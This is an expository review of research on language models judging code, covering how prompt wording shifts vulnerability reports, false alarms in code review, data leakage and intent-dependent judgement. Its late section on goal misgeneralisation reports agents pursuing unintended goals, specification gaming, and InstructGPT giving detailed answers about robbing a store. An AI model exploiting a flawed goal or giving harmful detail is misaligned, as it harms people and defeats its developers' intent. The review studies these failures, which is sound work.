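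In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether functions had security vulnerabilities. They kept the code the same and changed one of three things: how they framed the task, who they said had written the code, or what they said an earlier check had found. Each change had two versions, and each version had a reassuring and an alarming form.

| What changed | Reassuring | Alarming | Average effect |
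|---|---|---|---|
| Task framing | Recognising safe code avoids delays; or: verify that the code follows guidelines | Missing a vulnerability can cause a breach; or: identify violations of guidelines | 33.2% |
| Earlier result | Marked safe; or: passed the checks | Marked vulnerable; or: did not pass | 23.5% |
| Author | Senior security engineer; or: long-time contributor | New junior developer; or: first-time contributor | 18.4% |

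The effect is the difference in detected vulnerabilities between the two forms, as a percentage of the number detected with a neutral prompt. If a model detects 80% of vulnerabilities with the neutral prompt, 80% with the alarming form and 60% with the reassuring one, the effect is 25%. The averages use the size of each difference and ignore its direction, so they don't measure how much more the models reported. Repeating the same prompt changed detection rates by about 3 percentage points, far less than most of these effects.

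The guideline version comes closest to comparing "Confirm that this is correct" with "What is wrong?". On C and C++ code, asking models to verify that the code followed guidelines lowered detection by 3.5 points from the neutral prompt, while asking them to identify violations raised it by 16.1 points. Shahriar and colleagues point out that these are different tasks, so some change in the models' answers may be appropriate.

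Warning about a security breach, by contrast, barely changed detection on average. The reassuring wording paired with it, which mentions the drawbacks of false alarms, lowered detection by 25.4 points. The models may already have treated a missed vulnerability as serious, so only the concern about false alarms added new information.

#### Detections and false alarms

The C and C++ test contained 435 vulnerable functions and 435 sound counterparts, so the researchers could also count false alarms. False alarms rose and fell almost exactly with detections. When the researchers plotted one change against the other for every model and version, the slope was 0.994. GPT 5.2, for example, flagged 82.7% of the vulnerable functions and 79.5% of the sound ones when asked to verify compliance, and 94.2% and 93.3% when asked to identify violations.

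Shahriar and colleagues compare the wording to a volume knob that changes how often a model answers "vulnerable" without changing its ability to distinguish vulnerable code. The comparison fits, but these models had hardly any such ability to lose. With the neutral prompt, *d′* calculated from the published rates was between about −0.1 and 0.6 for all eight. A model that can't distinguish the vulnerable function from its counterpart will inevitably flag more of both when it becomes readier to report. The results therefore show that alarming words didn't help the models discriminate, but they are weak evidence about whether such words make discrimination worse.

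The wording of a prompt may affect how well a model distinguishes vulnerable code from sound code. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 73.1% of the vulnerable functions and 63.5% of the sound ones. With a warning about a breach, it flagged about 67% of each.

Some models' detection rates also moved in the opposite direction. GPT 5.2's rate was 9 points lower than with the neutral prompt when it was told that an automated analysis had marked the code as vulnerable, and higher when it was told that the author was a senior security engineer. Claude caught 12 vulnerabilities only when told that the author was the junior developer and 15 others only when told that it was the engineer, so its total barely changed.

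The researchers examined nine vulnerable functions that GPT 5.2 had called safe but flagged once they attributed the code to the engineer. All nine count as new detections, but the model identified the real flaw in only two and was partly right about two more. In one of the other five, a duplicate name could crash the program, but GPT 5.2 reported a dangling pointer that did not exist. Nine cases are few, and the models had at most ten words for an explanation. Still, a rise in the hit rate can evidently come largely from flagging vulnerable code for the wrong reason.

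### When a judge should change its criterion

A change of criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. If inexperienced developers write more vulnerable code, a judge has some reason to flag their code on weaker evidence. Shahriar and colleagues argue that the models misused such information, because closer inspection of sound code should not produce more false alarms. That is true of a perfect inspector, but a fallible one should accept more false alarms when a fault is more likely, so whether the models erred depends on how much they changed their criterion.

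When a prompt states how common faults are, Bayes' rule determines how much that should change a model's judgements. After a judge examines an item, the odds that it is faulty equal the initial odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. If 20% of items are faulty, the initial odds are 1 to 4, and if 80% are, they are 4 to 1. An ideal judge's odds for every item should therefore be 16 times higher when it is told that 80% of items are faulty than when it is told 20%, whatever the item contains.

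Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on a different judgement, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. He used six open models, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The prompt stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI, and he calculated each model's odds from the probabilities it gave the two possible answers.

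Before post-training, the models multiplied their odds by only 1.2 to 4. After it, five of the six overreacted, by factors from about 40 to more than 50,000. When Laubrock retested three post-trained models with a sentence that gave the same information but named the share of human texts first, two of them overreacted less.

The share of texts that the prompt said were AI-written mainly changed the criterion, *c*, which measures how readily the model answers "AI". Raising that share from 20% to 80% moved *c* toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. Across all 72, *c* changed by an average of 1.19. The model's ability to tell AI-written from human-written text, *d′*, changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction. The order of the two options in the question also moved *c*, by 0.78. One base model, OLMo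 2, called 89% of short messages AI-written with one order and none with the other.

These models mostly judged authorship badly, so here too their ability to tell cases apart could not have fallen much. The experiment still suggests caution with remarks such as "most of these submissions contain a bug", because a model may give even a true remark far too much weight.

### Why reassurance can backfire

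A model judging another model's work often receives that model's account of what it did along with the result. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a thorough-sounding account makes judges less critical. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that met either all of a customer's criteria or all but one. The recommendations came with no account, a short summary, a detailed list of checks, or a detailed list that included a claim to have verified the criterion at issue. The prompt always included the customer reviews that would expose an error.

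All these accounts argue that the recommendation is right, yet they made the judges more likely to reject it. The following results are averages over the five models:

| Account | Bad recommendations rejected | Good recommendations rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed checks | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
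| Detailed checks with extra verification claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

In the security test, most models became less critical when they were told that the code had passed earlier checks. The instructions may explain the difference, because Chen and colleagues told the judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and to verify its claims, and a longer account contains more claims to verify.

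The judges often couldn't verify them, because the reviews didn't show which restaurant they were about. The judges cited this problem in about 60% of the false alarms. When the researchers labelled each review with its restaurant, the judges stopped citing it and the number of false alarms fell sharply. But false alarms still rose with the length of the account in three of the five models, partly because the judges treated a criterion that no review confirmed as one the restaurant had failed.

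The models differed widely. Without the labels, Qwen3-Next 80B rejected 58% of the good recommendations when given no account and 96% when given the most elaborate one. The rate rose much less for Claude Opus 4.6 (from 22% to 30%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (from 26% to 37%). Qwen was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100 on average) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9).

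The test used only 19 tasks, and the errors were easy to find. The judges caught nearly all of them with every kind of account, so the experiment can't show whether a persuasive account would hide a subtler error.

### A threshold or a preference for "No"

Jin and Chen asked whether the code met the requirement, so answering "No" meant reporting a fault. A model that tends to answer "No" would therefore look like a strict reviewer. If the question were "Does this code have a fault?", the same tendency would make it look lenient. The criterion *c* can't separate a tendency to answer with a particular word from the amount of evidence a model needs before it reports a fault.

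Dong and colleagues separated the two by reversing the question. In their test, FlipAct, they give a model a physical situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and ask whether using the tool is a wise choice. They use a fixed rule to score each case from −3 to 3 according to how much the tool would help, and any score above zero counts as a "Yes". They find the score at which the model switches from mostly "No" to mostly "Yes". A model that switches above zero is too reluctant to recommend the tool.

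They also asked reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" recommends the tool. Let *t* be the model's real threshold and *b* its preference for "No". The preference makes the model look more reluctant with the original question and less reluctant with the reversed one, so the two measured thresholds are

$$\tau_{\text{original}} = t + b$$

$$\tau_{\text{reversed}} = t - b$$

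The average of the two switching points is the model's real threshold, and half their difference is its preference for one answer. If a model switches at 3 with the original question and at −3 with the reversed one, its threshold is 0 and its preference for "No" is 3, so its apparent reluctance comes entirely from that preference.

Four of the 16 models that Dong and colleagues tested in this way came close to this pattern: three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B. Their preference for "No" amounted to 3 to 4 points on the scale, and their real thresholds were within a point of zero. The other twelve remained reluctant after the researchers removed the preference.

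The results concern tools rather than bugs, but the method would work for code. Asking both "Is this code correct?" and "Is this code faulty?" would show how much a judge's strictness depends on whether "No" or "Yes" means rejection. Jin and Chen did not reverse their question. GPT-4o rejected more programs with their longer prompts, and a preference for "No" could explain this only if it grew as the prompts got longer.

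A model's readiness on one kind of question is also a weak predictor of its readiness on another. Among 18 models, the FlipAct threshold was almost uncorrelated with the criterion on three of four other tests of when to act. The correlation on the fourth was moderate, but it depended on three models.

### How much of the effect is a change of criterion?

In most of these experiments, a change in discriminability would have been hard to detect. The judges of restaurant recommendations and GPT-4o with the longer prompts caught nearly every fault, so their *d′* depends heavily on the correction. For the judges of vulnerabilities and authorship, discriminability started so low that it could hardly fall.

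The results for Claude, Gemini and Mistral on HumanEval fall between these extremes and are more informative. Each model's *d′* changed by at most about 0.3 between prompts. With 164 pairs of programs, each *d′* has a standard error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so these changes could be due to chance. But a real change of that size would matter. For a judge with a neutral criterion, a fall in *d′* from 2.0 to 1.7 lowers accuracy from 84% to 80%.

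Dong and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a model's threshold and its discriminability can change separately. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that made them answer "Yes" more readily, then trained four models to imitate copies of themselves whose activity had been shifted in that direction. All four became readier to recommend a tool, and none showed a significant change in discriminability. For two of the models, the researchers could also rule out anything but a small change. Training on correct answers, by contrast, improved discriminability and also moved the threshold.

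Some prompts may make a model worse at telling buggy programs from correct ones, as well as changing how readily it reports bugs. On the 40 *QuixBugs* tasks, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 72.5% of the buggy programs and 52.5% of the correct ones when it gave only a verdict. When it also had to explain and repair, it rejected 70% and 77.5%, which is slightly worse than guessing. The sample is small, but if the prompt had changed only how readily the model reported bugs, both figures would have moved in the same direction.

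A prompt that gives the judge a better procedure might also help it tell correct work from faulty work. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, asked models to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does, and then compare the two. GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the correct HumanEval programs with this prompt, and 52.4% when asked only for a verdict. However, that experiment contained no buggy programs, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 100%.

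## Judging a program without its purpose or its training data

A program has a functional fault when what it does differs from what it should do, so a judge has to know both to find one. A reader who can follow the code can see what the program does, but what it should do comes from elsewhere, such as a written requirement, a customer or a law. The same lines can therefore be faulty for one shop and correct for another, as with the discount function.

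Software testers call this the test oracle problem. A test runs a program on an input and compares the output with the right one. The oracle is whatever supplies the right output, such as a worked example, an older version of the program or a person who knows the business. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) considers a user who asks a language model for code, receives one program and has no tests or examples to check it with. This leaves the user only the written specification to trust. If that is missing too, a judge has to guess the program's intent from the code, which is unreliable when the code is faulty.

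Incorrect code can mislead a model even when the model also has the requirement. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models received a requirement in plain language and an incorrect program. They had to write a formal specification, which is a statement of the required behaviour precise enough for software to check. A faithful specification should reject the incorrect program. The models wrote a valid specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. Over half of the specifications that accepted an incorrect program did so because they described what the faulty code did. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 82%.

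### Faults that show without the purpose

Some faults can be recognised without knowing what a program is for, because hardly anybody wants a program to crash, loop forever or read memory outside an array. But whether such a failure can happen often depends on code elsewhere. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) gives the example of a function in the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite that divides by one of its arguments, `num_splits`, and crashes if that argument is zero. If all the code that calls the function checks for zero first, the crash can't happen. Researchers in program analysis therefore distinguish manifest bugs, which appear whatever the calling code does, from latent bugs, which appear only under certain conditions in the calling code.

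To find out how common latent bugs are, Risse and colleagues took 300 functions, mostly in C, that three popular datasets label as vulnerable. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours studying the functions and the patches that had changed them, and concluded that only 151 really contained the vulnerability. All 151 vulnerabilities depended on something outside the function, usually the behaviour of another function it called or the values of its arguments, and occasionally a type definition, a global setting or the state of the user's system. The two researchers agreed on this question for 98% of the functions.

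They also took 90 functions labelled as secure and tried to invent surrounding code that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded with 82.

These results undermine a large body of research. Of 81 papers on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning, published at leading venues from 2020 to 2024, 88% had a model classify single functions. To show how some detectors can still score well on such tests, the researchers trained a simple classifier using only how often each word occurred in a function. On the BigVul dataset, it reached an F1 score of 86%, against 96% for the best published detector. F1 combines the share of real faults that a detector reports with the share of its reports that are right. On the DiverseVul dataset, however, the simple classifier scored only 11%, against 48% for the best detector.

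A single function can't justify a flat "vulnerable" or "secure", but it can still contain evidence. For example, a missing check for zero makes a vulnerability more likely, even though a caller might perform the check. The 82 invented settings show that a vulnerability is possible, but they don't indicate how often real programs would contain one.

Risse and colleagues consider letting a detector abstain when the function alone doesn't show whether it is vulnerable. Since they found no self-contained vulnerabilities, such a detector would hardly ever report one. They also suggest that the model could state the condition under which the function would be vulnerable, or write an example program in which it is. For the TensorFlow function, the answer would be "vulnerable if `num_splits` can be zero". Someone with access to the whole program could then check whether it can be zero.

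### Adding the code around a function

*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm caused by missing code. A function assembled a message from several parts and stored its length in a 16-bit number. Messages over 64 kilobytes overflowed that number, so the program reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. A patch fixed this by using a larger number type. When GPT-4o received only the patched function, it still reported a vulnerability, reasoning that the helper function `erealloc` might fail to obtain memory and return nothing. `erealloc` actually ends the program if it fails. GPT-4o's reasoning would have been right for the standard function with a similar name, and a human expert without the helper's code could have made the same mistake.

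Li and colleagues argue that studies of isolated functions have underestimated language models for this reason. They tested 13 models on 400 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, supplying the helper functions, type definitions and other code relevant to each vulnerability. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, was 67% accurate, and the models misjudged only about 10% of the patched functions.

Two features of the test make these figures hard to compare with the earlier ones. First, the researchers used their knowledge of each patch to select the surrounding code, and the models had to analyse only the relevant lines, which were marked with a `//potential` comment. A reviewer looking for an unknown bug has no such marks. Second, the researchers did not count many false alarms as errors. If a model flagged a patched function for a reason unrelated to the original vulnerability, they counted this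 as a correct "no problem" under lenient scoring, and under strict scoring they told the model to ignore that complaint and look again. They did this because unrelated complaints may also come from missing context, but a programmer would still have to deal with them.

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgements of the same functions with and without surrounding code. Each vulnerability involved more than one function. In one case, a function in the software library libgit2 reported success while returning an empty result, which was dangerous only because its caller used the result without checking it. Four models judged each function alone, with the functions it calls, or with the functions that call it. The table gives the share of vulnerable functions that the models identified. Each pair of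 figures covers only functions that had both versions of the prompt, so the figures for functions judged alone differ slightly between pairs.

| Model | Alone, then with functions it calls | Alone, then with functions that call it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2%, 97.9% | 96.8%, 97.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100%, 95.5% | 99.3%, 96.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73.8%, 54.0% | 70.6%, 69.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.6%, 84.2% | 87.8%, 77.0% |

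Adding more code never helped much and sometimes lowered detection. The drop was statistically significant for GPT-4.1 Mini when it was also given the functions that the tested function calls, and for GPT-5 Mini when it was given the functions that call the tested function. Every function in the test was vulnerable, so there were no false alarms to count. The results therefore can't show whether the two models became worse at recognising vulnerabilities or only less inclined to report them.

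The researchers checked a sample of Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations by hand and found that it had correctly identified the vulnerability in 93.6% of cases from the function alone, so it wasn't simply answering "vulnerable" every time. This is compatible with Risse and colleagues' findings. A model can identify a risky division even when the code it is given doesn't show whether any caller passes zero, and that is enough in a test where every function is vulnerable. The models may also have encountered some of these published vulnerabilities in training.

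Missing code is not always the main cause of false alarms. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), some judges rejected correct functions because they couldn't see the definition of something the code used, even when it was part of Java's standard library. But misreading the code was a more common cause, accounting for 19% of the false rejections.

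### False alarms in code review

A reviewer on a real project usually sees more than a single function. Programmers submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes with a title and a description. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Human reviewers had asked for substantial changes in half of them. The other half had no known problem, so any complaint about them counted as a false alarm. A language model then matched each review tool's comments with the problems that people had raised.

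The tools did badly. The best of them, PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 23% of the problems, and only 17% of its comments matched one. It raised 1,101 false alarms in all. To find out why, three of the researchers examined 100 that concerned how the code behaves and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Applying a rule while ignoring the surrounding code | 48% |
| Treating a large change as risky without understanding the developer's intent | 17% |
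| Vague advice with nothing to act on | 16% |
| Not knowing the conventions of the project or field | 13% |
| Mistaking a deliberate departure from usual practice for an error | 3% |
| Other | 3% |

The right information would not necessarily have prevented the 78% of false alarms that involve surrounding code, intent or conventions. In one example from the largest group, the tool warned that a line in the astronomy library Astropy could fail if a variable was of the wrong type, but the same set of changes had explicitly created the variable with the right type. The tool probably had access to this information and didn't use it.

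In the example of a missing convention, the tool flagged `is S.true` as an error in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. This is the standard way to compare a value with SymPy's own version of "true", and it prevents an error. A sentence in the prompt explaining the convention might well have been enough to avoid the false alarm. The 17% figure for misunderstood intent is uncertain, because with a sample of 100 the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 26%. The researchers assigned the causes afterwards and didn't rerun the reviews with the missing facts added.

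#### Does access to the whole project help?

Zeng and colleagues also compared a simple prompt containing the description and the changes with an agent that could also search the entire project. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent raised fewer false alarms per pull request than the simple prompt (1.62 compared with 2.28) but found slightly fewer problems (19.1% compared with 21.3%). With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent found more problems (22.7% compared with 14.3%) but raised nearly twice as many false alarms (2.34 compared with 1.22). Neither model became much better overall, with F1 rising from 11.7% to 13.1% for Gemini and to 12.2% for Claude. PR-Review, which uses a more elaborate prompt but has no access to the rest of the project, reached an F1 of 19.4% with Gemini.

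Adding selected code also gives mixed results. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight models a summary of each pull request and the changed lines, and the models found 15% to 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when Kumar added information about the surrounding code, and worse again with information about the tests. Kumar suggests that the additions diluted the models' attention. This explanation is surprising because the prompts grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, which is short for a current model.

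By contrast, *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) reports that the best combination of nearby code and similar past changes raised an exact-match score for the resulting revisions by 3.76 points when the model had to list all issues. The same additions raised the score by only 1.16 points when the model had to report just the main issue, so how much extra context helps can depend on what the prompt asks for.

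The code supplied as context must also be relevant. In an example from *AACR-Bench* (2026), an automatic search supplied code that had little to do with the change, so the model could find only problems visible in the changed lines, such as spelling mistakes and style violations. The paper recommends agents that look up code as they need it. Such agents must identify what information is missing, which earlier models often failed to do. When *SecVulEval* (2025) asked models to name the arguments, functions and definitions needed to judge a vulnerability, all the models performed poorly on arguments, and none identified any relevant fact about the system on which the program would run.

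#### Judging quality from the changed lines

Judgements of a program's quality depend on its intent even more than judgements of its behaviour do. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a code review system that Meta provides to more than 5,000 of its engineers. One model reads the changed lines, with a few unchanged lines around them, and lists possible issues. A second model scores each issue from 0 to 10, and the system removes issues that score low or fail certain fixed rules. When users rate its comments, they mark them as helpful about 60% of the time.

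In one example, a programmer changed two files so that each chose between old and new ranking settings, depending on a switch named `FLAG_use_old_rank_settings`. The system correctly pointed out that both files now contained the same logic, which a shared function would avoid. This comment is useful if the switch is permanent, but the name suggests that it may be temporary. If the team plans to delete the old settings after a week, the duplication will disappear by itself and the comment is of little use. The changed lines don't show how long the switch will stay.

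Meta's system has one kind of context that isn't in the prompt. Wong and colleagues trained the first model on about 5,000 code changes with comments by Meta's reviewers, so it could learn what the company's programmers usually object to. This may help it judge code that depends on a convention, like the one in SymPy, but not code that depends on a team's plans for next week.

### Leaving out a requirement, and being misled by one

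None of these experiments isolates the effect of stating a program's purpose. Zeng and colleagues supplied the description of the change in both conditions, Kumar included a summary in every prompt, and the studies of single functions never stated a purpose. A direct test would present the same faulty and sound programs with and without their requirements, and count hits and false alarms in each condition. Supplying the requirements doesn't eliminate false alarms. Jin and Chen always supplied them, and models still rejected many correct programs, sometimes for breaking rules the models had made up.

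The closest evidence comes from a study of code writing, *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed one requirement from each of many programming problems and had ten models attempt both versions. On HumanEval, where a short description carries most of the information, the share of problems solved fell by 11.8 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 4's share fell from 95.7% to 86.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems with long descriptions, the average fall was only 0.9 points.

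The researchers attribute the difference to repetition. Competition problems also contain examples, input formats and limits, which often let a reader work out what is missing. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of *n* different positive whole numbers, no two of which add up to *k*. The researchers removed the words "distinct positive". Taken literally, the problem then has no answer, because negative numbers can make the sum as small as one likes. But the examples still give the answer for *n* = 5 and *k* = 4 as 18, the sum of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Including an example can therefore help make up for details a programmer leaves out of a description.

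#### A constraint that seemed to do harm

Sometimes a model solved a problem only after the researchers removed a requirement. One problem describes cities connected by roads, without any loops, and asks for the shortest trip that visits every city. The best trip uses every road twice, except those on the longest path through the network, which it uses once. In the example, the roads have a total length of 9 and the longest path has a length of 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. With the full description, the model instead subtracted the length of the longest single road, 4, and got 14. When the researchers deleted the line limiting each road's length to a billion, the model used the correct method.

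Akli and colleagues think the limit, together with a nearby warning about overly large numbers, led the model to reproduce a familiar but wrong solution. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and almost any change to a prompt will turn some failures into successes. On LiveCodeBench, removing a requirement produced 294 new successes and 387 new failures across the ten models.

They place more weight on problems that several models solved only without the requirement, since a coincidence seems less likely there. But at least two models improved on only 27 problems, and about 31 would be expected if each model's new successes had fallen on random problems. The count therefore provides no evidence that particular requirements systematically misled the models. Some requirements may still have misled a model, and the formal specifications that copied faulty code show that material in a prompt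 can lead a model away from the stated requirement. For writing code, though, the evidence indicates that omitting a relevant requirement is the greater risk, since doing so on HumanEval caused 240 new failures and only 47 new successes.

Another drawback of using well-known benchmarks in such experiments is that models may have been trained on them. According to Akli and colleagues, earlier research found that 8% to 18% of HumanEval overlaps with training datasets. A model that has memorized a problem may not need the description to work out what the program should do, so an experiment that withholds the description could underestimate how much models rely on it when judging programs.

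### A loan classifier with 96% accuracy

With a trained model, even complete code and a clear purpose may not be enough, because much of the model's behaviour comes from data that the code only refers to. Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and a programmer shows a judge this script:

```python
train, test = train_test_split(loans, test_size=0.2)
model.fit(train[features], train["repaid"])
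model.score(test[features], test["repaid"])   # 0.96
```

The script sets aside a random fifth of the rows for testing, trains a classifier on the rest and measures its accuracy on the test rows. If every applicant appears in the table only once, this procedure is standard and sound, and the bank can expect about 96% accuracy on similar applicants.

Now suppose that every applicant appears twice, perhaps because the bank stored each application again when it was approved. The random split puts the two rows in different parts of the data much of the time. For any test row, there is an 80% chance that the same applicant is also in the training data. This is data leakage: information from the test has reached the training. If the classifier has memorised those applicants and gets them all right, its accuracy *a* on the remaining 20% follows from

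$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times a = 0.96$$

so *a* is 0.8. If 80% of applicants repay their loans, the bank could do equally well by predicting that everybody will. The classifier would then be worthless, with the same code and the same score as in the sound case. A judge could reach the right verdict only if someone told it whether applicants can appear more than once.

The same applies to fairness. A classifier that is 96% accurate overall can be 98% accurate for a group that makes up nine tenths of the applicants and 78% accurate for everyone else. And if the bank filled in the `repaid` column from the decisions of former loan officers, the classifier has learned to imitate those officers, including any prejudices they had.

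#### Leakage in practice

Evertz and colleagues measured how much leakage can inflate a score. They trained a code model to detect vulnerabilities and mixed part of the test data into its training data. With 20% of the test data included, F1 rose by about 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it kept rising almost in proportion to the amount leaked. The versions of the model differed in their training data, which a judge of the training code might never see.

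Of the 72 papers that Evertz and colleagues reviewed, 57% had data leakage. Readers can often say only that leakage is likely, because the test data were online before the model was trained and the developer hasn't published its training data. The researchers tried to determine whether commercial models had seen the test data by asking them to reconstruct the messages that programmers had attached to particular code changes, but no model reconstructed any of them. This doesn't rule out leakage, since a model can benefit from having seen a text without being able to repeat it.

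Testers can also look for traces of leakage in a model's behaviour. *SrDetection* (2026) describes a detector that works without the training data, and applies it to 15 public code models. It found strong signs of leakage for the benchmark BigCodeBench and, in several Qwen2.5 models, for APPS. The signs were moderate for HumanEval and weak for MBPP. If no description of the training data is available, someone who wants a verdict on a trained model can supply this kind of evidence instead.

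These studies measure leakage and its effects, but they don't test whether a language model acting as a judge would notice it, or whether a description of the data would help. One could test this with the loan example by giving the judge the same script with no description, with a statement that each applicant appears once, and with a statement that applicants appear repeatedly. A good judge should approve the script if each applicant appears once and reject it if applicants appear repeatedly. With no description, it should either ask about the data or make its verdict conditional. The same design would work for unfairness, with a description of how the bank obtained the labels.

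### When the code and the rewards are both correct

A trained model can also go wrong even if its code has no mistakes and its programmers rewarded only the right behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that competently pursue a goal their designers did not intend. During training, this goal leads to the same behaviour as the intended one, so both earn the same rewards, and the difference appears only in a new situation. The paper includes only models that can still do what their designers wanted in that situation but behave as if they were aiming at something else.

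In one example, researchers trained a program to visit coloured spheres in the right order, rewarding it for each correct visit. An expert program that knew the order was present during training, and the learner found that it could succeed by following the expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a program that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The learner still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it followed the new program and was penalised repeatedly. The reward rule was correct, so a judge who read only that rule would have missed the problem, which was that the training never included a program that went the wrong way.

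Sometimes the cause is visible in the code but looks harmless. In a simple game, a player collects apples for points and can pick up shields against monsters. Shah and colleagues trained one player on games of 25 steps and tested it on games of 200. Monsters are nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so collecting shields makes sense. In the longer games, the player often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. Training on games of 100 steps solved the problem. A judge could see the number 25 in the training script, but would also need to know how long the monsters usually last and how long the real games will be.

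Examples in a prompt can have the same effect. The researchers gave the language model Gopher ten sample conversations in which a computer asks for the values of unknown variables and then works out a sum. Each sample was correct on its own, but all ten had exactly two unknowns. When a user then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering, although the prompt included an instruction to give the result once all the values were known.

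Cases are hardest to classify when nobody is sure what the training rewarded. OpenAI used people's ratings of answers to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model still gave detailed answers to harmful questions, such as how best to rob a grocery store. Shah and colleagues list this as a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which the model learned to be informative even when that does harm.

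But during training, the people who rated the answers had instructions to put helpfulness above the other two aims, so they might have rated a detailed answer about robbery highly. In that case the model did what the ratings rewarded, and the fault was in the instructions. This is specification gaming, where a model exploits a flaw in the stated goal. If the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, the ratings were right and the model generalised wrongly from them. New instructions for the raters would address the first fault, and a wider range of training questions would address the second. We can't tell which fault occurred from the model's code or its answer about the robbery. InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters would have disagreed, with some scoring such an answer high and others low.

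## Why wording matters more when the intent is missing

If a prompt doesn't state what a program is for, a judge has to guess, and the wording of the question can influence the guess. "Find the bug in this function" suggests that the discount function has a bug, and the obvious candidate is its treatment of customers aged exactly 65. A judge influenced by this wording will assume that those customers should get the discount. If the prompt states that the discount starts at 66, the judge doesn't have to guess whether they should.

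### A simple model of the guess

This idea can be written as a formula:

$$P(\text{report})=\sum_i P(\text{intent}_i \mid \text{wording}) \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{program, intent}_i)$$

The chance that the judge reports a problem is the average of its chances under each possible intent, weighted by how likely that intent seems given the wording. Statisticians call this a mixture. The mixture here is only meant to explain the idea, its numbers are invented, and language models may not compute anything like it.

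Suppose a judge reports a problem with probability 0.95 if 65-year-olds should qualify and 0.05 if they should not. With a neutral question that makes both intents equally likely, the chance of a report is

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.50$$

If "find the bug" raises the probability of the first intent to 0.9, the chance becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

Only the judge's assumption about the shop's policy changes between the two cases. How well it reads the code and how much evidence it requires stay the same.

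Once the prompt states the policy, one intent has probability 1, so the chance of a report depends only on that intent and is either 0.95 or 0.05, whatever the wording. The mixture also predicts that wording has no effect when something is a fault under every intent, such as an endless loop.

A judge can be insensitive to wording even when the intent is missing. In the example, "find the bug" changes the odds of the first intent from 1:1 to 9:1. If the judge had already given that intent a 99% probability, the same ninefold increase in the odds would raise the chance of a report only from 94.1% to 94.9%. If a verdict stays the same after rewording, the request may have been clear, or the judge may have already given a high probability to an intent nobody stated.

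*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) uses a similar average to measure ambiguity. A model generates several clarifications of a request and answers the request under each. The method then separates the uncertainty caused by differences between the clarifications from the uncertainty that remains within each. For the neutral question about the discount function, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss, and 0.71 bits of it come from the missing policy. With "find the bug", the amount from the missing policy falls to 0.30 bits, although the new wording adds no information about the policy.

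### What an answer would be worth

The same numbers show when a judge should ask about the policy. Suppose the first intent has probability 0.7. If the judge proceeds as if it were true, its verdict is right with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.68$$

If the judge asks first, it is right 95% of the time, 27 percentage points more than if it doesn't ask. Asking is worthwhile when that improvement is worth more than the delay. If a wrong verdict costs the shop $100, the answer saves $27 on average, so the judge should ask even if the question takes up $10 of a programmer's time. If a wrong verdict costs only $10, the answer saves just $2.70 on average, and the judge should go ahead without it.

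This is why a fixed rule such as "ask if less than 80% sure" works badly across tasks with different stakes. On four tasks, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compared such thresholds with a calculation of what each question was worth. The calculation did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives, without any tuning.

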